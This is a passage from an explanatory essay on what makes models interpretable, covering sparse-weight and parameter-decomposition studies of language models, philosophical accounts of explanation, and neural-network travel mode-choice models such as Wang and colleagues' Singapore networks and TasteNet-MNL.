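They set each sampled weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. They gave the passages for each weight to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that checks nearby tokens and returns true or false, such as "the current token is a digit".

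To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and measured how much of the damage this undid. They call this share the recovery. They then did the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule does not hold, and call the resulting share the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If the loss is 2.341 when the weight works only where the rule holds, the recovery is 0.9, because the weight undoes 0.009 of the 0.010 increase. If the loss is 2.348 when the weight works only elsewhere, the recovery there is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes rules that score well only because they hold almost everywhere.

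One weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model has the rule "the token is *import* or *from*". Keeping the weight only at those two words prevented all the damage caused by removing it, while keeping it everywhere else prevented none.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared that model with a sparse and a dense model from Drori and with Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. A rule can fit by chance the passages it was based on, so in their strict test a weight's average score on ten new samples of text had to pass clearly.

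| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and training text but differ in sparsity. The strict test widens the gap between them. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but kept the four models in the same order, so the order is more reliable than any single percentage.

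Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count weights of zero as trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. That conclusion is true but generous, because only the nonzero weights affect a model's output. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model failed the strict test. Among the nonzero weights with the largest effects, roughly a quarter passed.

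Some of the failures are due more to the limits of the rule language than to the weights. For example, one weight stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that could look only at the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Allowing the rule to look back eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Rules of this type cannot easily express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person", so the true share of weights with a describable role may be higher.

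Examining single weights can also correct a label for a whole unit. One unit in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech. Some of its incoming weights raise its value at "said" and "whispered", others lower it at "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops.

However, a passing score gives less information than a readable coefficient, because the rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. The cost coefficient of −0.2 in the toll example gives the size and direction of an effect. Yet it might fail this test, because it matters whenever the two routes differ in cost, which could be in more than half of the choices.

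### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Sparse training requires a new model. Other researchers start with an existing dense model and rewrite its weights as a sum of simpler parts, hoping the parts are readable even though the weights are not.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 24 weight matrices in a 67-million-parameter language model. They split the matrices into parts that must add up to the original weights. Each part computes one weighted sum of a layer's inputs and adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to its outputs. A separate network estimates which parts the model needs at each position in the text. Removing any combination of the unneeded parts should barely change the model's predictions. During training, an optimiser searches for the combination whose removal changes them most.

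The method produced about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needs an average of 205 at any position. Many can be described simply. For example, one is active at the word "it", and another at conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Allowing more parts did not increase the number of active ones, which suggests that this number depends on the model rather than on the method's settings.

The parts do not reproduce the model exactly. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text, compared with 2.72 using all the parts and between 2.94 and 3.02 using only the needed parts. The original model had reached a loss in that higher range after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the predictions far worse.

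This stricter test is relevant to the problem that Drori found. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts that predict a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". When they removed all the other parts at once, 14 parts were enough. When an optimiser could choose which of the others to remove, they needed 158 parts and the set of 14 failed completely, so the short, readable explanation had left out most of the computation.

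They also edited the model by hand, changing the output pattern of one part that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small add-on that they trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They acknowledge that they chose this example because it looked easy.

One difficulty is that the same matrix can be split into parts in many ways. Suppose a layer passes on cost and time unchanged. We can describe it as one part that copies cost and another that copies time. We can also describe it as a part that computes cost + time and adds half of it to both outputs, and a part that computes cost − time, adds half of it to the cost output and subtracts half from the time output. Both descriptions give the same results, but only the first is easy to read.

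Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reduced this freedom by tying each part to a pattern in the values that pass through the model. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. To measure readability, they showed a language model four passages where a part is active and one where a different part is active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for the parts they found in Google's Gemma-2-2B, compared with 20% for parts found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues had scored well on a similar test with their own small model, so their method may not carry over easily to larger ones.

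*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead approximates a dense matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This adds a layer of units between the two matrices, and each unit has few connections. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used, and it produced circuits with fewer connections in models of up to 27 billion parameters. A circuit with fewer connections is easier to inspect, but some of its units may still have no describable role.

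### Readable weights and correct models

Definition one therefore does not cleanly separate logit models from neural networks. Training can greatly change how many of a network's weights a person can describe, even when the architecture stays the same. Whether a model meets the definition also depends on the unit being described. A dense language model fails if the unit is a single weight, but may partly pass if the unit is a combination of weights. If the modeller can choose the combinations, the result depends on that choice as well as on the model.

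A modeller who can read a network still has to check whether it is right. The bracket circuit was readable, but it used a poor method of counting. Similarly, the printed weights of the seven-unit network show that unit 1 switches off for full-time workers without flexible hours once they earn more than about $51 an hour. Each extra dollar of income raises their value of time by about 70 cents below that point but only 51 cents above it. At $60 an hour, the network puts their value of time at $52 an hour, while the formula that generated the data gives $54.

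This bend can be located exactly from the weights, but only the formula shows that it is a mistake. Training probably did not correct it because only about 2% of the full-time workers in the artificial data earned enough to be affected. In a survey of real travellers, the same bend could be an accident of training or could reflect how well-paid people actually value their time. A planner would need more data on such people to tell which.

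## Explaining a model whose weights cannot be read

Choice modellers normally train dense networks, in which nobody can say what a single weight means. This condition is called weight-level opacity. The network's predictions may still have an explanation. The 0.5 in network A means nothing by itself, but a $2 toll on a $5, 30-minute route leaves 40% of drivers on it because each dollar above $4 lowers the utility of such a route by 0.2, so the toll lowers it by 0.4. This is a function-level explanation, which describes how the outputs depend on the inputs without referring to any weight.

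### Explanation and understanding

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend a stronger claim, that neural networks are explainable however complex they are. They write about medical AI, and their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. They see no need for a new notion of explanation for such systems, and apply four existing ones from the philosophy of science.

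| Account of explanation | What does the explaining | Applied to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Facts and at least one law, from which the outcome follows logically | The weights, the architecture and the input values entail the output |
| Inductive-statistical | Facts and statistical laws that make the outcome probable | The training procedure and the training data make accurate outputs probable |
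| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and the points where they interact | Signals travel between units and combine |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the outcome | Units and layers turn an input into an output, step by step |

The deductive account explains why the network put a particular mammogram in a particular class, while the statistical account explains why the network is usually right. The statistical account would cite the 41,479 mammograms in the training data to explain why the network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in tests.

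For network A and the toll, the deductive explanation consists of the nine weights, the costs and times of the two routes, and some arithmetic. For the tolled route, unit 1 outputs 7 + 15 − 10 = 12 and unit 2 outputs 14 − 8 = 6, so the utility is −0.1 × 12 − 0.05 × 6 = −1.5. The other route has a utility of −1.1, and the logit formula converts the gap of 0.4 into a 40% share for the tolled route. A network with a million weights needs a far longer calculation, but the conclusion follows from the premises just as strictly.

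Erasmus and colleagues generalise this point. A deduction is still a deduction if one of its laws is replaced with a hundred laws that together entail it, and a mechanism is still a mechanism if it gains more parts. Complexity may make an explanation worse, but in their view a complex explanation is still an explanation.

The deductive account requires a law, but the weights of one trained network look more like particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues treat the way the weights produce the output as a law-like premise. Whether they are right matters little, because the causal and mechanist accounts do not require laws.

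Complexity can prevent a person from understanding a model. On most philosophical theories, to understand something a person must have an explanation of it and grasp that explanation. Whether they grasp it depends on the person, so an engineer may follow an explanation of the mammogram network that a radiologist cannot.

Some philosophers reply that an account nobody can follow should not be called an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that even if understanding requires an explanation, someone who has an explanation may still lack understanding. This is correct, but it does not refute a philosopher who makes understanding part of the definition of explanation. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what the word "explanation" means.

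Researchers who study the insides of networks agree that a list of weights is of little use to a planner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every network has at least one trivial explanation of each output, the complete record of the calculation, which amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They call this record the straightforward explanation and say it is usually not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

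For Erasmus and colleagues, the missing step is interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations in several ways, two of which are useful here. An interpretation is global if it covers everything the original explanation covered, and local if it covers only a part. It can also be exact or approximate. In their example, a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is simpler than the full rule and exactly right. The statement that a dollar lowers utility by 0.2 on a 30-minute route above $4 is also local and exact.

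A common way to approximate a network is to feed it many inputs, record its outputs, and train a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to imitate them. With enough branches, the tree can match the network arbitrarily closely. But trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and pruning one to a readable size makes it less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues note that a large tree may therefore be only a different notation for something still too complicated to follow.

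### Explaining the workings and explaining the function

In Lipton's scheme, a function-level explanation is post-hoc, as are verbal justifications, pictures and lists of similar cases. It does not make the model transparent. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent only if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time.

Lipton observes that people, too, are interpretable only through post-hoc explanations. Nobody can inspect how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, but the doctor can give reasons and point to similar patients. Post-hoc explanation lets the modeller explain an accurate model without replacing it with a simpler one.

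A post-hoc explanation of a model may be false. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model produces sentences that explain them. Researchers trained the second model to match explanations from human players, so its sentences can be plausible without describing why the first model acted. He compares this with university admissions, where officials have credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender. He asks researchers who offer post-hoc explanations to state their purpose and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

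An elasticity is safer than a verbal justification in this respect because nobody trains a model to produce convincing elasticities. The modeller calculates an elasticity from the same function that makes the predictions, and anyone can check it by changing the input and running the model again.

Lipton's warning about saliency maps does apply. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a slight alteration would most change a network's output. It describes the network's behaviour only around that image, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Elasticities and values of time also describe a model's behaviour at one point. In a logit model with a linear utility, the slope of the utility is the same everywhere, so it only has to be measured once, but a network's slope at $7 may be a poor estimate of its slope at $9.

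Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a higher standard. They work on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out how networks compute their outputs, and they count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It concerns the network itself and not the larger software system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It traces the causal steps from input to output without gaps.
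- An experiment could show it to be false.

An elasticity fails the third condition because it connects an input to an output and leaves out everything in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call such an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's. They aim for explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's, layer by layer.

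The one-layer formula ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the two-layer formula ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) show the difference between function-level and mechanistic explanations. "The output rises with x between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere" is a complete function-level explanation of both networks. A mechanistic explanation of either would be false of the other, because their steps differ. If x were a toll, both networks would give the planner the same forecast for every possible toll, so the difference in steps would not affect the decision.

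Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for looking inside anyway, because a description of behaviour cannot list every possible input. It has to omit some or group them together, and either way it may fail on inputs unlike those already checked. This is a minor problem for a network with two inputs, since a planner can draw its whole function as a surface. But 25 inputs with only ten values each have 10^25 combinations. A few test runs could miss something like the bend in the value of time that was visible in the seven-unit network's weights.

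They also accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires a more precise explanation than monitoring it does. A planner wants to know how choices respond to a few inputs, so a function-level explanation is the right kind, provided it covers the travellers and prices in question.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, uses "functional interpretability" to mean understanding a model's whole function. He argues that this is probably necessary for fully understanding a model, because we must know what a model does before we can ask why it does it, but that it is not sufficient. Like Lipton, he thinks a linear model becomes harder to grasp as it gains inputs, but he sees this as true of models in general.

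### Understanding a model and understanding travellers

Räz also distinguishes understanding a model from using the model to understand something in the world. A function-level explanation provides the first kind of understanding but may not provide the second. Lipton makes the same point about causes. A model trained to predict learns associations, and two associated things may both be caused by something the model has no data on.

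Suppose driving is expensive mainly in the city centre, where parking costs a lot and trains run every five minutes. A network trained on real trips, without the train interval as an input, will learn that the probability of driving falls steeply as cost rises. A curve of that probability against cost would explain the network's predictions correctly, but it would exaggerate the effect of a toll in the suburbs, because the frequent trains in the centre cause part of the fall.

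This problem is no reason to prefer models with readable weights, since a logit model fitted to the same trips would also have an exaggerated cost coefficient. Lipton complains that the weights of linear models change with the choice of inputs, and Räz puts this complaint in the same category. Such problems concern the relation between the model and the world, and a person can perfectly understand a formula that is wrong. Surveys of hypothetical choices avoid much of the difficulty because the researchers set the costs and times themselves, but it remains uncertain whether people would do what they said.

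### Elasticities and values of time without coefficients

In a paper first posted in 2018, Wang and colleagues showed how to obtain the usual results of a choice model from a network's probability function. Let s_k be the probability that a person chooses option k, given all the inputs. The derivative ∂s_k/∂x is the rate at which that probability changes when the input x rises slightly and the other inputs stay the same.

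| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Market share of option k | Average of s_k over the people in the sample |
| Substitution between options k and m | s_k / s_m |
| Effect of input x on option k | ∂s_k/∂x |
| Elasticity of option k with respect to x | (∂s_k/∂x) × x / s_k |
| Value of time | (∂s_k/∂time) / (∂s_k/∂cost) |

Wang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the last ratio, so it gives the change in cost that would make up for an extra minute. Without the sign, it matches the usual definition. In the two-route logit model, each rate is a coefficient multiplied by P × (1 − P), which cancels in the ratio and leaves 0.05 / 0.2, or $0.25 a minute.

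A network has no coefficient, but its utilities have slopes, which may differ from one traveller to the next. When any input can affect the utility of any of the J options, the logit formula gives

∂s_k/∂x = s_k × [∂V_k/∂x − (s_1 × ∂V_1/∂x + … + s_J × ∂V_J/∂x)]

The sum in round brackets is the average effect of x on all the utilities, weighted by each option's probability. An option gains customers if x raises its utility by more than that average.

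The software that trains networks can calculate these slopes. A planner can also approximate them by changing an input slightly and running the network again. Both methods use the weights, but nobody has to know what the weights mean. If two routes in network A both cost $5 and take 30 minutes, adding a cent to the cost of one lowers its utility by 0.002 and its share from 50% to 49.95%. A 0.2% increase in cost has reduced the share by 0.1%, so the elasticity is −0.5, as in the hand-written formula. For two $3 routes, the elasticity is −0.15, half of what that formula gives.

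### One survey and one hundred networks

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to survey data from Singapore. In July 2017, each of 2,073 people considered seven hypothetical trips that varied in available modes, costs and travel times. The final data set had 8,418 choices among walking, public transport, ride hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle, with 25 inputs that included income, education, costs and times. The researchers used 5,050 choices for training, 1,684 for selecting a network and 1,684 for the final analysis.

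They first trained 100 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a modeller fixes before training, such as the number of layers. The most accurate network had five hidden layers. They then trained a network with its settings another 100 times on the same data. On average, these networks predicted choices about five to eight percentage points more accurately than a logit model with a linear utility.

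The average market shares were also much closer to the truth.

| Mode | True share | Average of the 100 networks | Logit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9.5% | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Public transport | 23.9% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Ride hailing | 10.8% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| Driving | 44.5% | 46.9% | 68.6% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 11.2% | 10.5% | 2.2% |

Individual networks hardly differed in this respect. The standard deviation across the 100 trainings was 2.1 percentage points or less for every mode.

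This result is weaker evidence for the networks than it seems. When a logit model has a free constant for each option, maximising the likelihood makes its average predicted shares equal the observed shares in the training data. An error of 24 percentage points for driving, on test data from the same survey, therefore probably reflects how Wang and colleagues specified or fitted this logit model, rather than a limit of logit models in general. A network with free constants at its output tends to match the shares for the same reason. A model with only constants would also match them without using cost or time at all, so matching the market shares does not show that a model can predict how people respond to a toll.

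Wang and colleagues varied the cost of driving and held the other 24 inputs at their average values. Most of the 100 resulting curves looked reasonable, but they differed widely. They single out three networks, which correctly predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of choices outside the training data. In the first, the probability of driving falls from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rises from $7 to $9. A planner who relied on this network would expect a $2 toll on a $7 trip to stop most people from driving. In the third, the probability of driving rises steeply once the cost passes $25.

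Models with such different curves can have similar accuracy because accuracy depends only on whether the person chose the option with the highest predicted probability. Probabilities of 55% and 95% for the chosen option both count as one correct prediction. The curves also describe a traveller who is average in 24 ways at once, and the survey may have included few people like that.

The figures for the first curve are not entirely consistent. Wang and colleagues also report that at the curve's steepest point, an extra dollar changes the probability by about 6.5%. They attribute the discrepancy to the difference between the slope at a point and the average slope over an interval. But a curve that drops by 88.8 percentage points over two dollars must somewhere fall at a rate of at least 44 points per dollar, so either the two figures use different scales or one of them is wrong.

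### Why equally accurate networks disagree

Wang and colleagues name three causes: sensitivity to hyperparameters, non-identification and local irregularity.

A network with many layers and loosely restricted weights can fit almost any pattern, including accidents in the data, while a very restricted network may miss real patterns. Hyperparameters set the balance between these errors. Some of the networks with random hyperparameters had completely flat cost curves, and those networks put the share of driving at 80.4% on average. Searching for good hyperparameters, as Wang and colleagues did, largely deals with this problem.

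It cannot account for differences among 100 networks with the same settings. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to what they call model non-identification. Training ends when no small step improves the fit, and a network has many such stopping points. These points give different functions with similar accuracy, unlike networks A and B, which are two ways to write the same function. By contrast, the likelihood of a standard logit model has a single peak, so repeated fits end with the same coefficients.

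Local irregularity is a sharp drop or a rise in a curve that should decline gently. Training rewards a good fit to the data as a whole, which a network can achieve even with an absurd slope in a region with few choices. The third network's rise above $25 occurs where the training data are sparse. In practice, this cause is hard to separate from non-identification, because networks can differ most where there are few data to constrain them.

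Slopes are also harder to get right than probabilities. Suppose the true probability of driving falls by two percentage points per dollar, and a network's curve follows it with a small zigzag that repeats every 50 cents and stays within half a percentage point of the truth. The zigzag alternately adds and subtracts four points per dollar, so the curve's slope switches between a rise of two points per dollar and a fall of six. The network would forecast market shares very accurately, but half of its cost elasticities would have the wrong sign.

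This is a problem for the measure that Wang and colleagues proposed in their companion paper on statistical learning theory. They define "interpretation loss" as the average squared difference between the true and estimated choice probabilities, reasoning that a modeller can derive most economic quantities from the probability function. For the zigzag curve, the loss is at most 0.005², or 0.000025, which is almost perfect. By this measure, they found networks more interpretable than a logit model for two options, except when the modeller had complete knowledge of the choice task and the sample was smaller than about 10,000. A low loss is good evidence that a network's market shares are accurate, but much weaker evidence that its elasticities are.

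### What averaging repairs

Wang and colleagues recommend averaging over the 100 networks, over the people in the sample, or both. The average of the 100 cost curves is smoother than most of the individual curves. It falls most steeply between about $5 and $20 and rises only slightly at costs above $25. Averaging works because errors that differ from one network to the next partly cancel.

But an average can be smooth even when no single network's response is. If each of 100 networks had a cliff at a different cost between $5 and $20, their average would slope gently over the whole range. The average may still forecast better than any single network, but its slope would partly measure how much the cliff's location varies between networks.

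Averaging cannot remove errors that most of the networks share. When driving costs more than $20, the average curve for public transport declines as driving becomes more expensive. Wang and colleagues consider this unlikely, because people who give up driving should switch to other modes.

The elasticities have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report how each mode responds to its own costs and times, and all 14 of these averages are negative, as they should be. The average responses to the costs and times of other modes should be positive, but 16 of the 56 are negative. For example, a one per cent rise in the cost of ride hailing lowers the probability of walking by an average of 2.35% across the 100 networks. The standard deviation is 7.6, so the standard error of the average is 7.6 / √100 = 0.76. The average is about three standard errors below zero, so training more networks would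 probably not change its sign.

Single networks are much less reliable than the averages. The average elasticity of driving with respect to its cost is −1.9, with a standard deviation of 5.0 across networks. If the values followed a bell curve, more than a third of the networks would predict that driving becomes more popular as it becomes more expensive. Fewer would make this error if a few extreme networks produced the spread, which is also possible.

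Values of time are the most fragile because they are ratios of slopes, so a small error in a denominator near zero can change both their size and their sign. Suppose an extra minute lowers the probability of driving by 0.5 percentage points. If an extra dollar lowers it by 2 points, the value of time is $0.25 a minute, or $15 an hour. If an extra dollar lowers it by only 0.1 points, the value is an absurd $300 an hour. If an extra dollar raises it by 0.1 points, the value is an equally absurd minus $300 an hour.

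Values of time varied greatly across the 100 networks, and some were negative. In one network that Wang and colleagues examined, the median traveller in the test data had a value of time of $27.80 an hour, but a sizeable group had negative values. They consider the median reasonable because it is close to the average hourly wage of American workers and falls within the $5.70 to $70 range they derive from earlier research. But the respondents lived in Singapore, and the range is too wide to rule out much.

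Welfare calculations also needed averaging. To find what a one-dollar cut in the cost of driving is worth to people, a modeller divides the change in utility by the utility of a dollar, which is another slope. Wang and colleagues averaged this slope for each person over the 100 networks because single networks could give unreasonable values. They estimated a gain of about $520, compared with $491 from the logit model.

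Unlike averaging over networks, averaging over people can hide large differences between groups, as in the toll example with two kinds of driver. The quantities that Wang and colleagues found most trustworthy are averages over people.

### When a model counts as interpretable because elasticities can be computed

Han and colleagues observe that most claims to have built an interpretable network rest on the popular fourth view, which requires only that a modeller can compute quantities such as elasticities from the model. Wang and colleagues' formulas show how easily a network meets that requirement.

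Nearly every choice model meets this definition, because anyone who can run a model can change an input and record what happens to the probabilities. Even an untrained network with random weights has elasticities. If interpretability meant only this, calling a model interpretable would give a planner no reason to choose it over another.

Han and colleagues reply that a model with unreasonable values is not interpretable. They cite Wang and Zhao's 2018 results, in which the probability of choosing an option could rise with its cost, and values of time could be negative, zero or infinite. They largely agree with Wang and colleagues about what networks do, but disagree about whether reliable averages are enough to make a network interpretable.

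Their reply is right about travellers but goes too far if it means that an absurd value explains nothing. The drop from 96.6% to 7.8% is not credible evidence about people in Singapore, but it correctly explains one network's forecasts and gives a planner a good reason to reject that network. Räz's distinction applies here because the planner has understood the model and therefore will not use it to understand drivers.

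A negative value of time shows that something is wrong, but a plausible value, such as $27 an hour, does not show that a network is right, because a wrong network can produce it by chance. The same is true of a logit model. A researcher can calculate an elasticity and a value of time from a cost coefficient of +0.2, which has the wrong sign, just as easily as from −0.2, and a coefficient with the correct sign may still be far too large.

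Repeated training provides another check that does not depend on prior beliefs about travellers. If 100 networks fit the data about equally well but give 100 different answers about a $2 toll, the survey and the training method do not determine the answer, even if every answer is plausible. A modeller who trained only once and got the first of the three networks could calculate every quantity in the table of formulas correctly, but the 60.2% accuracy would not show that another run might have produced a completely different response to the toll.

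## Definition two: the model's form comes from theory, not from data

Under the second definition, a model is interpretable if researchers took its specification from a theory of how people choose, rather than using an algorithm to find it in data. The coefficients can still come from data, as they do in a logit model.

The two-route formula meets this definition because it expresses the theory that drivers weigh money against time and take the route with the higher utility. Network A fails because training determined how cost and time combine, including the bend at $4. Nobody can apply this test by examining the model alone, so a planner who finds the formula in a report has to ask whoever devised it how they arrived at it.

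### What a theory adds

The best argument for this definition is that a network can match the true function exactly without explaining why people choose as they do. Suppose a network correctly predicts that a $2 toll will reduce a route's share of drivers from 50% to 40%, and the city then considers refunding the $2 to everyone who pays. A theory that assumes drivers care about the total cost of a trip predicts that the refund will cancel the toll and return the share to 50%. A network with separate inputs for tolls and refunds, trained on data without any refunds, has no basis for predicting the refund's effect. The theory's assumption could be wrong, but the planner at least knows to check it.

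A theory can also cover cases outside the data. In the discount example, the formula and the one-unit network fitted the data equally well but made different predictions about whether a lower cost would attract drivers. The theory that people prefer cheaper trips favours the formula, although it supports only the direction of the change, not its size.

These are good reasons to want a theory behind a model, but the modeller does not have to start with one. If a computer search had produced the two-route formula, a modeller could still recognise it as a trade-off between money and time. The forecasts about refunds and discounts would then have the same justification.

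### Mechanisms and short equations in physics

Physicists and engineers have a similar debate about equations that algorithms discover in data. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) classified 16 works in this field. All 16 treated an equation as interpretable if it was short and used familiar functions. Only two also examined whether its terms had a physical meaning.

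Rowan and Doostan argue that knowing the mechanism matters more than having a short equation. They imagine an experiment in which someone pushes on the end of a beam with force F and measures how far it moves, u. An algorithm fits the equation

u = λ_1 × F − λ_2 × F²

where λ_1 and λ_2 are positive numbers. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer as it deforms. Now let F be the hours a student spends studying and u the student's test result. The equation is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the two terms represent.

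Rowan and Doostan's example is Kepler, who published three short and accurate laws of planetary motion in 1619 without knowing why they held. About 70 years later, Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity. In their view, Kepler's laws became interpretable only then.

Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model they can derive. One such component is the function that gives the energy stored in a stretched material. One published version of this function, found by an algorithm, fills a whole line with logarithms and exponentials. Rowan and Doostan still consider it interpretable, and would say the same of a large neural network in its place, because the theory of materials determines what the output means.

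This proposal keeps the appeal of definition two, but a model's form no longer has to come from theory. Kepler's laws came from data and passed the test decades later, when they were derived from more basic principles, although the laws had not changed. Rowan and Doostan accept the odd consequence that a newly discovered basic principle is not interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from.

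In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use two words where Rowan and Doostan use one. They call a model interpretable if a person can understand or approximate how it works, and explainable if a person can also connect that understanding to existing scientific knowledge. By these definitions, Kepler's laws were interpretable from the start and became explainable with Newton. The two papers' disagreement about Kepler is therefore mainly about terminology.

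The separation helps because formulas written by people can lack an explanation too. Astronomers use simple formulas, calibrated on simulations, to describe how dark matter is distributed around galaxies. Gambhir and colleagues point out that astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve, but nobody can explain why the curve has that shape. Gambhir and colleagues treat learned and classical models as differing only in size.

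They also describe a problem case for definition two, in which an algorithm analyses gravitational data and returns Newton's formula with an extra term, α/r³, where r is the distance between two bodies. A physicist before the 1920s could have attributed the extra term to the algorithm's preference for certain formulas, trusted the result less, or suspected that Newton's theory was incomplete. Someone who accepts only forms that come from existing theory rules out the last possibility in advance. A choice modeller has even less reason to rule it out, because the assumption that people maximise utility is much less secure than Newton's law.

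### Specifications with a mixed history

Under definition two, one model can count as interpretable while an identical one does not. Suppose one modeller derives the two-route formula from theory, while another has a computer try hundreds of formulas and keeps the one that fits the data best, which happens to be the same formula. Both models make the same forecast for every toll, but only the first meets the definition.

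Most specifications fall somewhere between these cases. Han and colleagues write that modellers propose interactions, such as income × time, from prior assumptions and then check them with statistical tests. Under Koppelman and Bhat's rule against positive cost coefficients, a modeller who gets a positive estimate changes the formula. In both cases, the final specification depends partly on the data.

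Theory also leaves many details open. It may suggest that people with higher incomes pay more to save time, but not whether the relationship is a straight line. One of the logit models that Han and colleagues fitted to the Swissmetro survey has 136 terms that let personal characteristics change a coefficient or a constant. Deciding separately whether to include each term gives 2^136 possible specifications, or nearly 10^41. Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023) warn in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Mode Choice Analysis* that having to specify the utility in advance makes models subjective and potentially inaccurate.

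A form learned from data can also satisfy the theory. *AllotNet* (2026), which models people's moral judgements about humanitarian aid, cites Aouad and Désir's proof that a network mixing several linear utilities is a random-utility model. The network's predictions are therefore consistent with people who each choose the option with the highest utility.

Asking where each part of a specification comes from is therefore more informative than asking about the whole. Sifringer and colleagues explicitly split the utility into a "knowledge-driven" part and a "data-driven" part. Han and colleagues divide it differently in their hybrid model, TasteNet-MNL.

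### How TasteNet-MNL works

MNL stands for multinomial logit, the logit model for two or more options. Choice modellers call a coefficient, such as the one on time, a taste because it expresses how much a person cares about something. In an ordinary logit model, the modeller writes down how tastes depend on personal characteristics, whereas in TasteNet-MNL a neural network learns this relationship.

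For a choice between options that differ in cost and time, the utility of option i is

V_i = constant_i − cost_i + β(z) × time_i

Here z is the list of a person's characteristics, such as income and working hours, and β(z) is the time coefficient that the network produces for that person. The cost coefficient is −1, so −β(z) is the person's value of time. Training adjusts the network's weights and the remaining coefficients together. The modeller can add a penalty for large weights.

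A person's characteristics go into the network, while cost and time go only into the formula. For any one person, the model is therefore an ordinary logit model with a linear utility. Income can also change the value of time. The hybrid of Sifringer and colleagues instead adds the network's output to the utility, so income could make the train more attractive but could not make a person more sensitive to each minute on it.

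Nothing so far prevents the network from producing a positive time coefficient, which would mean that people like slower trips. Han and colleagues prevent this by passing the network's raw output, u, through one of two functions:

- −ReLU(−u) leaves negative numbers as they are and replaces positive ones with zero.
- −exp(−u) turns every number into a negative one. For example, 1 becomes −0.37 and −1 becomes −2.72.

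The transforms rule out wrong signs for everyone, whereas a network that is only penalised for wrong signs during training could still produce one for a new person. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026), which tests TasteNet again, uses the exponential transform for time, cost and the interval between trains.

With these constraints, the model can never predict that an option will become more popular when its cost or travel time rises. Some of the networks that Wang and colleagues trained did predict this. The guarantee applies even to people unlike anyone in the data, so this piece of theory does what defenders of definition two want. But the guarantee comes from the constraints on the model, and would hold equally well if someone had first noticed the pattern in data.

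Definition two doesn't clearly classify TasteNet-MNL. Theory determines how cost and time enter the utility, and with what signs, but data determine how tastes vary between people. The whole model could pass by analogy with Rowan and Doostan's definition, because the network, like the stored-energy function, has an empirical shape but an output whose meaning is set by the surrounding theory.

### A test with artificial travellers

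The seven-unit network described earlier comes from a test of whether TasteNet-MNL learns the right tastes. Han and colleagues generated 14,000 artificial choices between two options. They used 10,000 for training, 2,000 for selecting a network and 2,000 for the final test. The true time coefficient was

β = −0.1 − 0.5 × income − 0.1 × full + 0.05 × flex − 0.2 × income × full + 0.05 × income × flex + 0.1 × full × flex

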